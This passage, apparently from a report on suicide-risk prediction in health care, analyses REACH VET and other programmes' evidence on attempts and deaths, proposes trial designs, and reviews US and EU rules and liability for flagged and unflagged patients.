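If complacency comes from competing tasks, giving reviewers fewer tasks should help. *Machine Learning Models for Predicting Mental Health Crises in Adolescents* suggests limiting alerts per shift, as hospitals have done with sepsis warnings, and reporting a model's performance at a fixed alert rate. None of the studies it reviewed had measured the burden of alerts, so the right limit is unknown. Each health system has to find its own, perhaps by checking whether reviewers catch fewer planted errors late in a long list.

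A limit on daily reviews also needs a rule for the flags left over. At 15 minutes a record, a nurse with two protected hours a day can review eight flags. If 12 arrive, the remaining four should go to a colleague or to the top of the next day's list, because letting them lapse would in effect raise the threshold for review without anyone being told.

The other routes to help are easy to protect. Any member of staff or worried relative should be able to add an unflagged patient to the call list. Clinics should keep asking patients about suicidal thoughts whatever the model's output, particularly as routine screening and safety planning are better supported by evidence than flags are. For unflagged patients, the screen should show "not on this month's list" rather than "low risk".

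The call list shows whether names still come from clinicians and families. If they supplied a third of the names before the model was in use, and a year later nearly all the names come from the model, the model may be finding the same people sooner, or staff may have stopped looking. Someone should read the records of recent unflagged patients to find out which.

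## Measuring whether reviewed outreach helps

By September 2021, VA providers had attempted outreach for 99% of the veterans whom REACH VET flagged. That figure doesn't show whether the veterans' care changed, or whether fewer of them attempted suicide or died by it. VA has published evidence on all three questions, and its evidence on changes in care is much stronger than its evidence on suicide deaths.

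### Whether staff completed the steps

The table uses figures from McCarthy's slides to show the share of flagged veterans for whom staff had documented each step. The last row is the product of the two rows above it.

| Step | March 2017 | December 2018 | September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator acknowledged the flag | 87% | 98% | 100% |
| Provider acknowledged the flag | 51% | 91% | 99% |
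| Provider re-evaluated care | 46% | 88% | 99% |
| Provider attempted outreach | 43% | 86% | 99% |
| Attempts that reached the veteran | 74% | 71% | 89% |
| Flagged veterans reached | 32% | 61% | 88% |

The last row probably matters most to veterans, and its figure started much lower than the others. Some of the later contacts may date from earlier months, because most flags are repeats.

Averages also hid large differences between facilities. The share of flagged veterans with an outreach attempt ranged from 0% to 100% across facilities in April 2017, and from 81% to 100% by October 2020. VA's standard support consisted of policy memos, online training and written materials, according to *Learning health systems*. Lagging facilities could also get "facilitation", continuing individual advice to frontline staff on fitting the programme into their routine.

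*Impact of Implementation Facilitation on the REACH VET Clinical Program for Veterans* (2024) compared the six months before and after facilitation began at 23 facilities that were missing their targets. All four documented steps changed significantly with time, but facilitation had a significant effect only on attempted outreach. That may be because phoning a veteran is harder than acknowledging a flag, so advice is more useful. But facilities picked for poor results tend to improve anyway. Under an early plan described in *Proceedings of the 4th Biennial Conference of the Society for Implementation Research*, regions would have received facilitation in random order, which deals with this problem much better than a before-and-after comparison.

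Providers can complete a note template without anything changing for the veteran. By December 2018, they had documented a re-evaluation of care for 88% of flagged veterans. But among flagged veterans with no safety plan in the previous two years, only 16.8% got one within six months of entering the top tier, compared with 12.8% of similar veterans before the programme existed. Some of those who didn't get a plan may have needed some other help, or no further help.

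VA's figures for routine screening, which uses no model, have the same limitation. HMP Global Learning Network's *VA Reports Record Levels of Veteran Suicide Risk Screening and Follow-Up Evaluations* (2026) reports that 88% of veterans in VA care completed an annual screen and that 96% of those at risk had a follow-up evaluation and support plan within 24 hours. These completion rates are impressive, but they don't measure how many suicide attempts the follow-up prevented.

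### How the 2021 evaluation worked

McCarthy and colleagues compared 173,313 people before and after REACH VET began to find out whether the programme changed care or outcomes. Comparing flagged veterans before and after their own flag would have been misleading because of regression to the mean. A veteran often enters the top 0.1% because of a bad few months, perhaps with a suicide attempt or a hospital stay, and the next few months are usually better whatever anyone does.

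The researchers dealt with it by taking three differences, one after another. For suicide attempts, the calculation went like this:

1. They took veterans who entered the top 0.1% between March 2017 and December 2018, and compared the six months after entry with the six months before. The share with a documented attempt fell by 10 percentage points.
2. They did the same for veterans ranked just below the threshold, between the top 0.1% and the top 0.3%, who got no REACH VET outreach. Their share fell by 4 points, so the flagged group improved by 6 points more.
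3. They ran the model on records from March 2014 to December 2015, before the programme existed, and repeated both steps. The top tier had improved by 4 points more than the tier below it, although nobody had acted on the scores. Subtracting that 4 from the 6 leaves 2.

| Change in share with a documented attempt | Top 0.1% | Tier just below | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With REACH VET (2017–18) | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |
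| Before REACH VET (2014–15) | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |
| Effect attributed to the programme | | | −2 points |

The result includes all flagged veterans, even those no provider phoned. This is the right way to judge a programme, because people who answer the phone may differ from people who don't. But it also means the result describes REACH VET in its first two years, when the share of veterans reached rose from a third to three fifths, and the programme may work better now.

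The next table gives the main results. The adjusted figures allow for age and sex.

| Outcome over six months | Unadjusted | Adjusted (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed outpatient appointments per veteran | +0.39 | +0.31 (0.06 to 0.55) |
| Share of appointments missed | −1 point | −1 point (−2 to −1) |
| New safety plan, if none in the past two years | +3.6 points | +7.7 points (5.6 to 9.7) |
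| Mental health admissions per veteran | −0.06 | −0.08 (−0.10 to −0.05) |
| Days with an emergency department visit per veteran | −0.05 | −0.03 (−0.06 to −0.01) |
| Documented suicide attempt | −2 points | −5 points (−6 to −3) |

Care changed modestly. The adjusted estimates amount to one more completed appointment for every three flagged veterans and one fewer mental health admission for every 12 or 13. The number of outpatient mental health visits didn't change significantly. After adjustment, neither did the share of veterans with any safety plan on record, so the clearest gain in safety planning was among veterans who previously had no plan.

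### What "a 5% reduction" means

McCarthy and colleagues describe the adjusted result for attempts as "a 5% reduction in the probability" of a documented attempt, and others have repeated the phrase. The figure is in percentage points, though most readers would take it to mean that 100 attempts became 95. The researchers state that they calculated absolute differences, they calculated the unadjusted figure by subtracting one share from another, and they also describe a fall of 0.01 in the share of missed appointments as 1%.

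A relative reduction differs from a fall in percentage points. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 flagged veterans would otherwise have had a documented attempt within six months. A relative reduction of 5% would leave 95, a fall of two percentage points would leave 80, and a fall of five points would leave 50.

Halving suicide attempts would be an extraordinary result for a programme that consisted mainly of a record review and a phone call and reached only around half the people on its lists. There is also reason in the data to doubt the larger figure. The flagged groups before and after the launch were almost identical in average age (49.4 and 49.8) and in the share of men (94% and 93%), so adjusting for age and sex should have made little difference, but it more than doubled the estimates for both attempts and new safety plans. One possible cause is the conversion of the statistical model's results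 into percentage points, which can depend heavily on the age and sex assumed.

Even a two-point reduction is large compared with the measured changes in care. For every 100 flagged veterans without a recent safety plan, the programme produced about four to eight additional plans. For every 100 flagged veterans overall, it apparently prevented two to five from having a documented attempt. Either a large share of the extra plans prevented attempts, the conversations helped in ways nobody measured, or part of the effect isn't real.

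If the two-point figure is right, VA has to flag about 50 veterans to prevent one of them from having a documented attempt within six months. That would make outreach well worth the staff time. The two-point figure is the more believable of the two estimates, but it still depends on the study's design.

### Weaknesses of the design

Comparing differences works only if the groups' outcomes would have followed parallel trends without the programme. McCarthy and colleagues tested this assumption over the two years before veterans entered their tiers. It held for appointments but failed for every other outcome they could test, including attempts and admissions, so they added the third difference. Even then, they found significant diverging trends for everything except appointments. They describe these trends as close to zero, but a two-point effect is also close to zero. The evidence that flagged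 veterans kept more appointments is therefore stronger than the evidence that fewer of them attempted suicide.

The third difference also can't remove the effect of other changes for the highest-risk veterans between 2015 and 2017. If other reasons led VA facilities to put more effort into patients with recent suicide attempts, REACH VET's estimated effect would include the result of that effort.

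Attempts are also hard to count, because the figures depend on local staff reporting them. McCarthy and colleagues point out that staff who pay more attention to a veteran may learn of more attempts, which would hide some of the benefit. But a provider reviewing a newly flagged veteran's care might also find and report an attempt from three months earlier, which would raise the "before" count and make the later fall look steeper. According to McCarthy's slides, VA sites identify only about one in three suicides among veterans in VA care, so staff probably miss many attempts too.

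Several of the evaluators had also helped develop the VA's risk models. Their involvement is no reason to dismiss the work, and they published the failed tests along with the favourable results, but an independent replication would be useful.

VA could get a cleaner estimate by comparing the veterans just above the threshold at each facility with those just below it. The two groups have almost the same estimated risk, but only the first gets outreach. This method, called regression discontinuity, would avoid relying on data from 2014. It would need years of lists, and many veterans just below the threshold will cross it a month or two later, which would shrink the difference in outreach between the groups. It would also provide little evidence about outreach to veterans with the highest estimated risk.

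### Deaths

The 2021 evaluation did not find an effect on suicide deaths. Within six months, 0.28% of flagged veterans died by suicide, compared with 0.25% of the top tier before the programme. After adjusting for the tier below, the rise was 0.07 percentage points, with an interval from −0.06 to +0.19. The study was too small to distinguish a useful benefit from no effect.

In *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) extended the analysis to veterans flagged up to June 2021 and followed them for as long as two years. They used 266,246 observations to compare the suicide rate in the flagged tier with the rate in the tier below. If outreach prevented deaths, the ratio of the first rate to the second should have been lower after the programme began.

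| Follow-up | Suicides | Ratio before REACH VET | Ratio with REACH VET | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 566 | 1.40 | 1.65 | × 1.18 (0.83 to 1.69) |
| 12 months | 841 | 1.34 | 1.68 | × 1.25 (0.94 to 1.67) |
| 24 months | 904 | 1.58 | 1.46 | × 0.92 (0.68 to 1.24) |

None of these changes is statistically significant. Deaths from all external causes and deaths from any cause didn't change significantly either.

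Despite the study's small size, the intervals rule some things out. If attempts had halved and deaths had fallen in proportion, the last column would show about 0.5, which is below all three intervals. The 12-month interval is hard to reconcile even with a 10% fall. But a phone call and a care review are unlikely to have raised suicides by a quarter, so the 12-month estimate is probably too high, either by chance or because the groups differed in ways that adjustment for age and sex didn't capture. Dent and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility. The same kind of error could have affected the result for attempts.

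They also suggest that attempts and deaths may respond differently. Compared with people who survive an attempt, people who die by suicide tend to be older, are more often men and have more physical illness, so REACH VET may help some groups less than others. That is plausible, and VA could test it by reporting attempt results by age and sex. A simpler explanation is that the fall in attempts was smaller than reported.

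### Why a study of deaths has to be so large

To compare two groups of equal size, a researcher needs about this many people in each:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share who die without the programme and p₂ the share who die with it. The 7.85 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If outreach cuts six-month suicide deaths by a fifth, from 0.28% to 0.224%, the study needs about 126,000 people per group. The number is so large because the formula divides by the square of the difference, which is only 0.056 percentage points.

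VA flags about 1,860 veterans a month for the first time, based on GAO's counts. Enrolling 252,000 of them would take more than 11 years, and half would have to go without outreach.

Detecting smaller effects requires far more people. For a 10% fall, the formula gives about 531,000 per group. McCarthy and colleagues had estimated that at least 430,598 observations were needed in total, which looks optimistic. Dent and colleagues estimated that about 1.4 million patients would be needed, even with 12 months of follow-up. At the rate their study accumulated veterans after the launch, VA would take about 30 years to reach that number.

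Attempts are a far more practical outcome to measure. Within 30 days of being flagged, 5.2% of patients attempt suicide or die by it. To detect a one-fifth reduction in that rate, a study would need about 6,500 people per group, or seven months of newly flagged veterans.

Researchers can't tell from VA's overall suicide rate whether reviewed outreach helps, because flagged patients account for so few of the deaths (1.9% in the data from Harris and colleagues). Even if outreach prevented a fifth of the deaths among flagged patients, the monthly total would fall by only about 0.4%, far less than it varies by chance.

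### The randomised trial at three health systems

The trial by Stumbo and colleagues randomises the order in which clinics start using the flag, and should give better evidence on suicide attempts. It covers 53 mental health clinics: ten at Kaiser Permanente Northwest, four at Henry Ford Health and 39 at HealthPartners. The clinics start using the flag in up to three waves, three to six months apart. This stepped-wedge design lets researchers compare each clinic with its own past and with clinics that haven't started, so they shouldn't mistake a trend that affects every clinic for an effect of the flag. The researchers leave out each clinic's training months, when only some clinicians will have seen flags.

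The main outcome is fatal and non-fatal suicide attempts within 90 and 180 days of a visit, taken from diagnosis codes, insurance claims and death records. To measure directly what the model adds to a questionnaire, the researchers will also count patients who completed a C-SSRS after the model flagged them, although they had skipped item 9 or denied suicidal thoughts. Because a flag can protect patients only if someone acts on it, the researchers will also test whether patients who got more follow-up care made fewer attempts.

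Data collection was due to end by January 2026, but no results appear to have been published by early December.

If the trial finds no effect, that result will need careful reading. The protocol lists an expected suicide attempt rate of 0.6% within 90 days and a detectable absolute difference of 1.5%. That can't be right as printed, because a rate of 0.6% can't fall by 1.5 percentage points.

The protocol is also inconsistent about whether the main analysis counts attempts after all visits or only after flagged ones. If flagged visits precede 43% of attempts, as in the study that produced the model, and acting on the flag prevents a tenth of those, attempts across all patients would fall from 6.0 to about 5.7 per 1,000. Detecting that change would take roughly 1.4 million patients in each condition, and the trial is expected to include about 395,000 altogether. Among flagged visits alone,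 the same benefit would lower the rate from 5.4% to 4.9%, and detecting that would take about 26,000 visits per condition. With more than a million visits and 4–5% of patients flagged, the trial could come close to that number, though repeat visits by the same people provide less information than visits by different people. The analysis of flagged visits is therefore more likely to detect a benefit of this size.

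These three systems also started with a high standard of suicide prevention. All of them already used the PHQ-9, the C-SSRS and safety plans, and Henry Ford has worked this way since 2001. A flag may add less in these systems than in a clinic that seldom asks about suicide.

Evidence from other Kaiser regions will be weaker. Kaiser Permanente Washington's primary care pilot covers about 500,000 patients, according to its registration, *Pilot Testing Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithms in Primary Care*. But its before-and-after comparison isn't randomised, compares a spring and summer with an autumn and winter, and doesn't measure suicide attempts. In Northern California, Hsin and colleagues have so far reported that the clinician managers they surveyed found the purpose of the score clear, and that the model was consistent with clinicians' judgement in reviews of individual cases. Both are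 useful checks on a launch, but they don't measure whether patients benefited.

### Programmes that need no model

The best evidence that a health system can reduce suicide attempts comes from care that didn't use a prediction model. *Effectiveness of Integrating Suicide Care in Primary Care* (Richards, Cruz and colleagues) reports the full results of the Kaiser Permanente Washington trial, in which attempts fell by 25%. Nineteen primary care sites started in random order. Patients answered two questions about depression each year. Those who screened positive completed the full PHQ-9, and those who reported frequent thoughts of self-harm then completed the C-SSRS. Patients with recent intent or plans were meant to get a safety plan the same day.

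Attempts and deaths within 90 days fell from 6.0 to 4.5 per 10,000 patients, with an interval for the difference from −2.6 to −0.4. Documented safety planning rose from 32.8 to 38.3 per 10,000. The trial began as a study of alcohol care, not suicide, and the clinics introduced care for depression and substance use at the same time, so safety planning may not explain the whole fall. The 5.5 additional plans per 10,000 would have had to be remarkably effective to prevent 1.5 attempts or deaths per 10,000.

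Zero Suicide is a broader approach combining screening, assessment, safety planning and treatment across a health system. Ahmedani, Penfold and colleagues (2025), in *Zero Suicide Model Implementation and Suicide Attempt Rates in Outpatient Mental Health*, followed six systems from 2012 to 2019, four of which introduced it in that period. Attempts declined afterwards in three of the four, by 0.7 per 100,000 patients per month in two systems and by 0.1 in the third. In the fourth, the median monthly rate changed little, from 35.0 to 34.3 per 100,000. Suicide deaths declined in two. The study tracked rates before and after each launch without randomising anyone, so other changes may have contributed. Still, coincidence is a less likely explanation for declines in three systems that started at different times than for a decline in one.

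Evidence from Parkland Health in Dallas concerns how often staff detect suicide risk and does not show whether attempts or deaths fell. Psychiatric News' *Universal Suicide Screening Uncovers Many Hidden At-Risk Patients* (2026) reports on 5.2 million encounters over the five years before and after Parkland began to screen every patient. Staff identified suicide risk at 0.7% of encounters before and 3.5% afterwards, and in outpatient clinics the figure rose from 0.04% to 1.6%. The same patient could count many times, and Parkland received more psychiatric patients after another psychiatric facility nearby closed in 2018. Among Spanish-speaking patients, staff still identified risk at fewer than 1% of encounters.

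A health system deciding what to fund next therefore has randomised evidence for screening followed by safety planning, but only observational evidence for outreach after an algorithm flags a patient.

UW Medicine's *Suicide intervention effort fails in tribal communities* (2026) reports that caring messages, which REACH VET providers can also offer, were not effective in a large trial in American Indian and Alaska Native communities. They may still work elsewhere, or alongside other care, but a programme that responds to a flag with little more than a message shouldn't assume the message will help.

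### A trial that would isolate the review

No study described here shows what a clinician's review of the record contributes. NIMH's *Study Shows REACH VET Program Effective for Veterans at High Risk* notes that the 2021 evaluation covered REACH VET as a whole and didn't assess its components. The program combined the flag, the review, the call and the extra care, so the evaluation can't show the effect of the review alone. In the three-system trial, the flag appears during a visit, so nobody reviews the record to decide whether to call the patient. The same was true of the Vanderbilt trial.

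Randomising patients to a call by default or to a review that can end in a decision not to call would be a very inefficient way to test whether review helps. Most patients would get a call either way, so the two groups would have nearly the same outcomes. If 4.0% of one group and 3.8% of the other attempted suicide, the trial would need about 147,000 people in each group.

A better design randomises calls among the patients a reviewer has decided not to call. The reviewer reads every flagged patient's record and writes down whether to call and why. Everyone the reviewer would call gets a call. A computer then picks half of the remaining patients at random to get a call anyway. The trial excludes patients who have asked not to be contacted or for whom a call would clearly do harm. If the patients who got the extra call make fewer suicide attempts than those who were not called, reviewers have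 been turning down people whom a call would have helped. If there is no difference, letting reviewers decide saves work with little harm to patients.

Suppose reviewers decline 30% of flags, 3% of the declined patients attempt suicide within six months, and a call prevents a fifth of those attempts. The trial would need about 11,500 declined patients in each group, which would require about 76,000 reviews. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take 19,000 hours, a year of full-time work for ten or eleven people. Only VA or several large health systems together could run a trial this large.

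VA could run this trial with veterans who are flagged again. Its policy already lets providers decide against another call to these veterans, so random assignment could only add contact. Each veteran should enter only once, so recruitment would take nearly three and a half years at minimum. The researchers would have to use hospital records and death certificates in the same way for both groups to identify attempts, because a caller who asks about suicide will hear of attempts that nobody would otherwise have recorded. They should also count police visits and involuntary admissions.

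This design tests only the decision not to call. A review can also make a call better, and a smaller experiment could measure that. Among patients due a call, half would hear from someone who had read the whole record, and half from someone who had seen only a one-page summary with contact details, current care and any warning of immediate danger. If Ruth were in the second group, her caller would not know that her sister had just died. The researchers could compare how many patients in each group agreed to talk, made a safety plan and came to their next appointment. Those outcomes are common enough that the experiment could detect a large difference with a few hundred patients per group.

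## Legal duties and responsibility for errors

Nobody has measured what a reviewer contributes, but the law already gives the reviewer a role, which varies between sets of rules. US rules for federal agencies apply to risky AI whether or not a person checks its output. US device law exempts some software because a clinician can check it. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk.

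### Federal agencies and high-impact AI

VA's duties come from the Office of Management and Budget's memo of 3 April 2025, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The memo classifies AI as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects health and safety, among other things. It presumes that AI used for patient risk assessment is high-impact. An agency that disagrees must explain why in writing to its chief AI officer and publish a summary.

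VA policy requires contact when the REACH VET model first flags a veteran, so VA would have a weak argument that the score is only a prompt and the provider decides on care. The argument is stronger for a repeat flag, when the provider does decide. But having a reviewer is not enough to avoid the high-impact label, since the memo states that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. The memo also covers risks that arise when an AI application "silently declines to take an action", which fits what happens to patients below the threshold.

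Before an agency deploys high-impact AI, it must test the system against expected real-world outcomes and write an impact assessment. Someone outside the development team reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. After launch, the agency must monitor for harm, train the people who use the system and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, it must also let people appeal against negative effects. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document all this. They must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply, unless the chief AI officer grants a waiver.

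The memo doesn't specify how long a reviewer needs or how many wrong flags they should catch. VA could probably satisfy the oversight requirement with a training course and a note template. The right to appeal is also of little use here, because a veteran the model missed has no way of knowing there is anything to appeal.

According to Nextgov, VA classified all its suicide-prevention tools as "safety- and rights-impacting" in its 2024 inventory of AI uses. The 2025 memo replaced those labels with a single high-impact category. VA's 2025 inventory, released in January 2026, lists 367 uses, and Air Force Times reports that 215 of them are high-impact. Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026) reports that REACH VET is on the list but doesn't give its label. It is probably labeled high-impact, given the memo's presumption and the 2024 classification.

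For high-impact systems in use, the inventory tracks whether the agency has completed steps such as testing, independent review and operator training. VA's press secretary told Military Times that VA discontinues any use it can't bring into compliance. GAO officials told the outlet that oversight requires records an outsider can follow, not just an agency's assurances.

The memo creates no rights for the public, so a family can't sue VA simply for skipping an impact assessment. It also doesn't apply to Kaiser Permanente, HealthPartners or any other private health system.

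### When a risk score is a medical device

Software that helps to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease can be a medical device, which may need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision support software for clinicians from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions, all of which software must meet to be excluded. The guidance is not binding and has no example about suicide, so the right-hand column below applies its reasoning.

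| Condition | A score like Ruth's |
|---|---|
| It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from sensors or laboratory instruments | Met, because the model uses diagnoses, prescriptions and visits |
| It uses medical information whose relevance accepted sources support | Mostly met, though a predictor such as living in the West is hard to defend |
| It supports the clinician's judgement without directing it | Arguable, because the output is a single score |
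| It lets the clinician independently review the basis for the recommendation | Depends on the display and the time available |

FDA eased its enforcement of the third condition in January 2026. It says it won't enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its examples include a score for future cardiovascular events and an estimate of the risk of death within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant. A cardiovascular score for the next 24 hours remains regulated. Ruth's 90-day score looks more like the first two examples.

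A forecast of suicide attempts a week ahead is harder to classify. FDA considers that software for time-critical decisions fails the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check it. But the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision becomes time-critical. The setting probably matters as much as the forecast period. A nurse working from a list can spend 15 minutes on a record, while an emergency doctor who gets an alert may have to decide within minutes whether a patient can go home. A company that sells suicide alerts to emergency departments should expect FDA to treat them as devices.

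For software to meet the fourth condition, FDA recommends that it identify its inputs, describe in plain language how its developers built and tested it, and show relevant facts about the patient, including missing data. Ruth's nurse could see and check each of the five entries that raised Ruth's score. Dana had seen a doctor twice in five years, so the display should warn that the model had almost no data on her. The clinicians in Kaiser Permanente Washington's pilot couldn't see the predictors behind a flag, so a commercial product with that display would probably fail the condition. FDA gives a similar example of a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram but doesn't show which variables mattered most.

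Even a good display allows only a partial review. The nurse can confirm that Ruth went to the emergency department six weeks ago, but she can't confirm that five such facts amount to a 5.2% risk. The legal test is whether the maker intends the software to enable an independent review, so the result is the same even if a reviewer never opens the record. FDA's guidance discusses automation bias, including clinicians' failure to act when the software doesn't prompt them, but it doesn't generally require makers to show that clinicians catch errors.

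The guidance also doesn't explain how it applies to a health system that builds a model for its own patients, as the VA and Vanderbilt did. The exemption covers only software for licensed, registered or certified health professionals, so a company whose product sends flags to unlicensed call-centre staff couldn't rely on it.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system, especially one that gives information or recommendations for a human decision, as a system that flags suicide risk does. Under Article 26, a hospital that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary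 competence, training, authority and support.

Requiring awareness offers only modest protection, since physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. The power to override matters more. A hospital that required a call after every flag, without exception, could have trouble complying with Article 14. An exception like VA's "clinically inappropriate outreach" entry would help.

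Whether a suicide risk model is high-risk under the EU AI Act depends partly on who made it. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (2025) says that an AI medical device is high-risk if an independent assessor, called a notified body, must examine it, as is the case for devices in class IIa and above. EU device law counts prediction as a medical purpose, and generally puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa. A model that a hospital buys from a company would therefore almost certainly be high-risk.

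The Medical Device Coordination Group, whose answers aren't legally binding, says that a model a hospital built for its own use would not be high-risk on these grounds. To qualify for this in-house exemption, the hospital must, among other conditions, not pass the device to another organisation and show that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. Two hospitals could therefore use nearly identical models, and only one would have to comply with Article 14. The Act separately lists certain uses as high-risk, including triage of emergency patients. A hospital-built model that decided how urgently an emergency department saw someone could count as triage, but one that produced a monthly outreach list probably wouldn't.

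None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national assessment bodies were not ready.

| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need outside assessment | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A system already in use before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. However, makers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed, which could affect public hospitals. Until then, a hospital's main duty under the Act towards the staff who review flags is to support their AI literacy. The 2026 amendment weakened that duty too, as hospitals previously had to "ensure" that literacy.

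The rules may change further. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise medical-device law and the AI Act's list of related product laws. The 2026 amendment has already moved machinery to a part of that list where most of the Act doesn't apply directly. If medical devices were moved there too, Article 14 would affect them only through medical-device law.

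### Liability for an unopened flag

In the United States, liability for a patient's death is mainly a question of negligence under state law. The family must show that the defendant owed the patient a duty, gave care below the professional standard and thereby caused the death. Courts have accepted for decades that a therapist can be liable for failing to protect a patient known to be suicidal. A California appeal court recognised such a claim in *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), though it refused to require the psychiatrist to warn the patient's parents. No court appears to have decided whether an algorithm's flag counts as knowledge that a patient is suicidal.

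Suppose the model flags Marcus for the first time, nobody opens the flag, and three weeks later he dies by suicide. If he was a VA patient, his family would sue the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act rather than the provider. The act protects the government from claims over policy judgements, but the Supreme Court held in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) that this protection doesn't cover an employee's failure to follow a specific, mandatory policy. VA gives the coordinator and the provider a week each, so the family could easily show that someone missed a deadline. But courts usually treat an organisation's own rules as evidence of the standard of care, not as conclusive proof.

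Causation would be much harder to prove. The usual test is whether proper care would more likely than not have prevented the death. If outreach prevents a tenth of deaths, then on statistics alone a call would have had a 10% chance of saving Marcus, and his family must show a chance above 50%. They would need facts specific to his case, such as an unanswered message asking for help that a reviewer would have found in his record.

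Some states also allow a claim for a lost chance of survival. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), Washington's Supreme Court let a case proceed over a late cancer diagnosis that had cut a patient's chance of survival from 39% to 25%. If a court valued a death at $1 million and awarded damages in proportion, a 10-point drop in the chance of survival would be worth $100,000. Other states reject such claims, and nobody has tested one involving a suicide flag in court.

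### Liability for a declined flag

Suppose a reviewer reads Marcus's record and decides against a separate call, and Marcus dies the following week. A clinician can be wrong without being negligent, so the court would ask what a careful reviewer would have done with the information available at the time. The detailed note in Marcus's record would help the defence. If the note said only "Flag reviewed, no action needed", the reviewer would have to try to reconstruct the reasons in court. VA policy also requires a clinical reason for not calling after a first flag.

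In Psychiatric Times' *Requiring AI-Driven Suicide Risk Stratification in Emergency Settings* (2026), opponents of mandatory AI argue that clinicians who have to dismiss warnings take on extra legal responsibility, but they cite no case. The concern is still reasonable, because a dismissal can leave a record of the warning and the response, and a jury that knows the patient died may harshly judge a clinician who considered the warning for only five seconds.

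Legal scholars have mostly approached the problem through the standard of care. Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in *JAMA* in 2019 that existing law encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, because following accepted practice protects them. An extra call to someone already in weekly therapy isn't accepted practice in most health systems, so a doctor who decides against one should be able to defend that decision today. That would become harder if calls after a flag became routine.

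### Liability for a death without a flag

The absence of a flag doesn't reduce a clinician's ordinary duties. If a receptionist ignored the call from Dana's brother because the model hadn't flagged her, the clinic could not use the low score as an excuse. Tom's family, however, would struggle to show that anyone had treated him carelessly, because neither his answers nor his notes gave any sign of danger.

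His family might instead argue that the health system set its threshold too high. VA would probably have a strong defence, because how many patients to flag is a policy choice about resources, the kind of decision the Federal Tort Claims Act protects. A private system has no such protection, but no professional standard sets a threshold. Even flagging ten times as many VA patients would have missed about nine in ten deaths.

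The family could also sue the company that made the model. US courts have not settled when product-liability law covers this kind of software. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must prove a defect but not negligence. One missed patient would hardly prove a defect, since a model can work as designed and still miss more than half of all suicide attempts.

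### How fear of liability changes outreach

Clinicians might be sued for deciding against a call but are very unlikely to be sued for making an unnecessary one, so their safest course is to contact everyone, whatever is in the record. For newly flagged VA patients this does little harm, because policy already requires the call. Calling everyone on a list of the top 5% would use up hours that staff need for patients like Ruth.

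Fear of liability is more dangerous when it affects what clinicians do after the call. Sending the police to a patient who hasn't answered, or admitting one who would be safe at home, may seem to protect the clinician, but it harms the patient. It may not protect the clinician either, since patients can sue over wrongful detention.

The first case suggests that an employer, at least, can be blamed for a flag nobody opened, because that is the easiest failure to prove. Some clinicians may still prefer not to look at flags, reasoning that they can't be blamed for what they never saw. A health system can reduce both temptations with a written rule that names who is responsible for each flag, sets a deadline and lists acceptable reasons for not calling. The rule would not prevent a lawsuit, but it would give clinicians something definite to follow. It would also make clear that management, not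 the reviewer, chose the threshold.

### The debate over requiring AI in emergency departments

At a national competition in May 2026, psychiatry residents debated whether accrediting bodies should require emergency departments to use AI to sort patients by suicide risk. Psychiatric Times summarises both sides of the debate. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, already requires them to use a validated tool to screen patients who come for behavioural health care.

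Supporters of requiring AI cite the Mass General Brigham study, in which models predicted attempts better than emergency clinicians' ratings did. They add that clinicians often exaggerate how much of the record they have read, and that AI would carry out the full review that is already part of good practice. They think a requirement would push hospitals to improve outdated record systems. They also argue that a model's bias is easier to find and correct than an individual clinician's. Their example is a commercial algorithm that used health care costs to measure illness and so underestimated the needs of people who used less care. It performed much better after researchers recalibrated it with direct measures of health.

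Opponents reply that the research is too weak to justify a mandate. They cite a 2025 assessment of 23 earlier reviews of AI suicide prediction, which rated only 4% of them as highly rigorous. They also calculate that if 1% of patients have the predicted event, a model that flags 90% of those patients and clears 90% of the others would be right in only 8.3% of its flags. In an emergency department, a false flag can lead to an involuntary hold. REACH VET, the supporters' main evidence of benefit, follows up outpatients over weeks, whereas emergency staff must quickly decide whether someone goes home.

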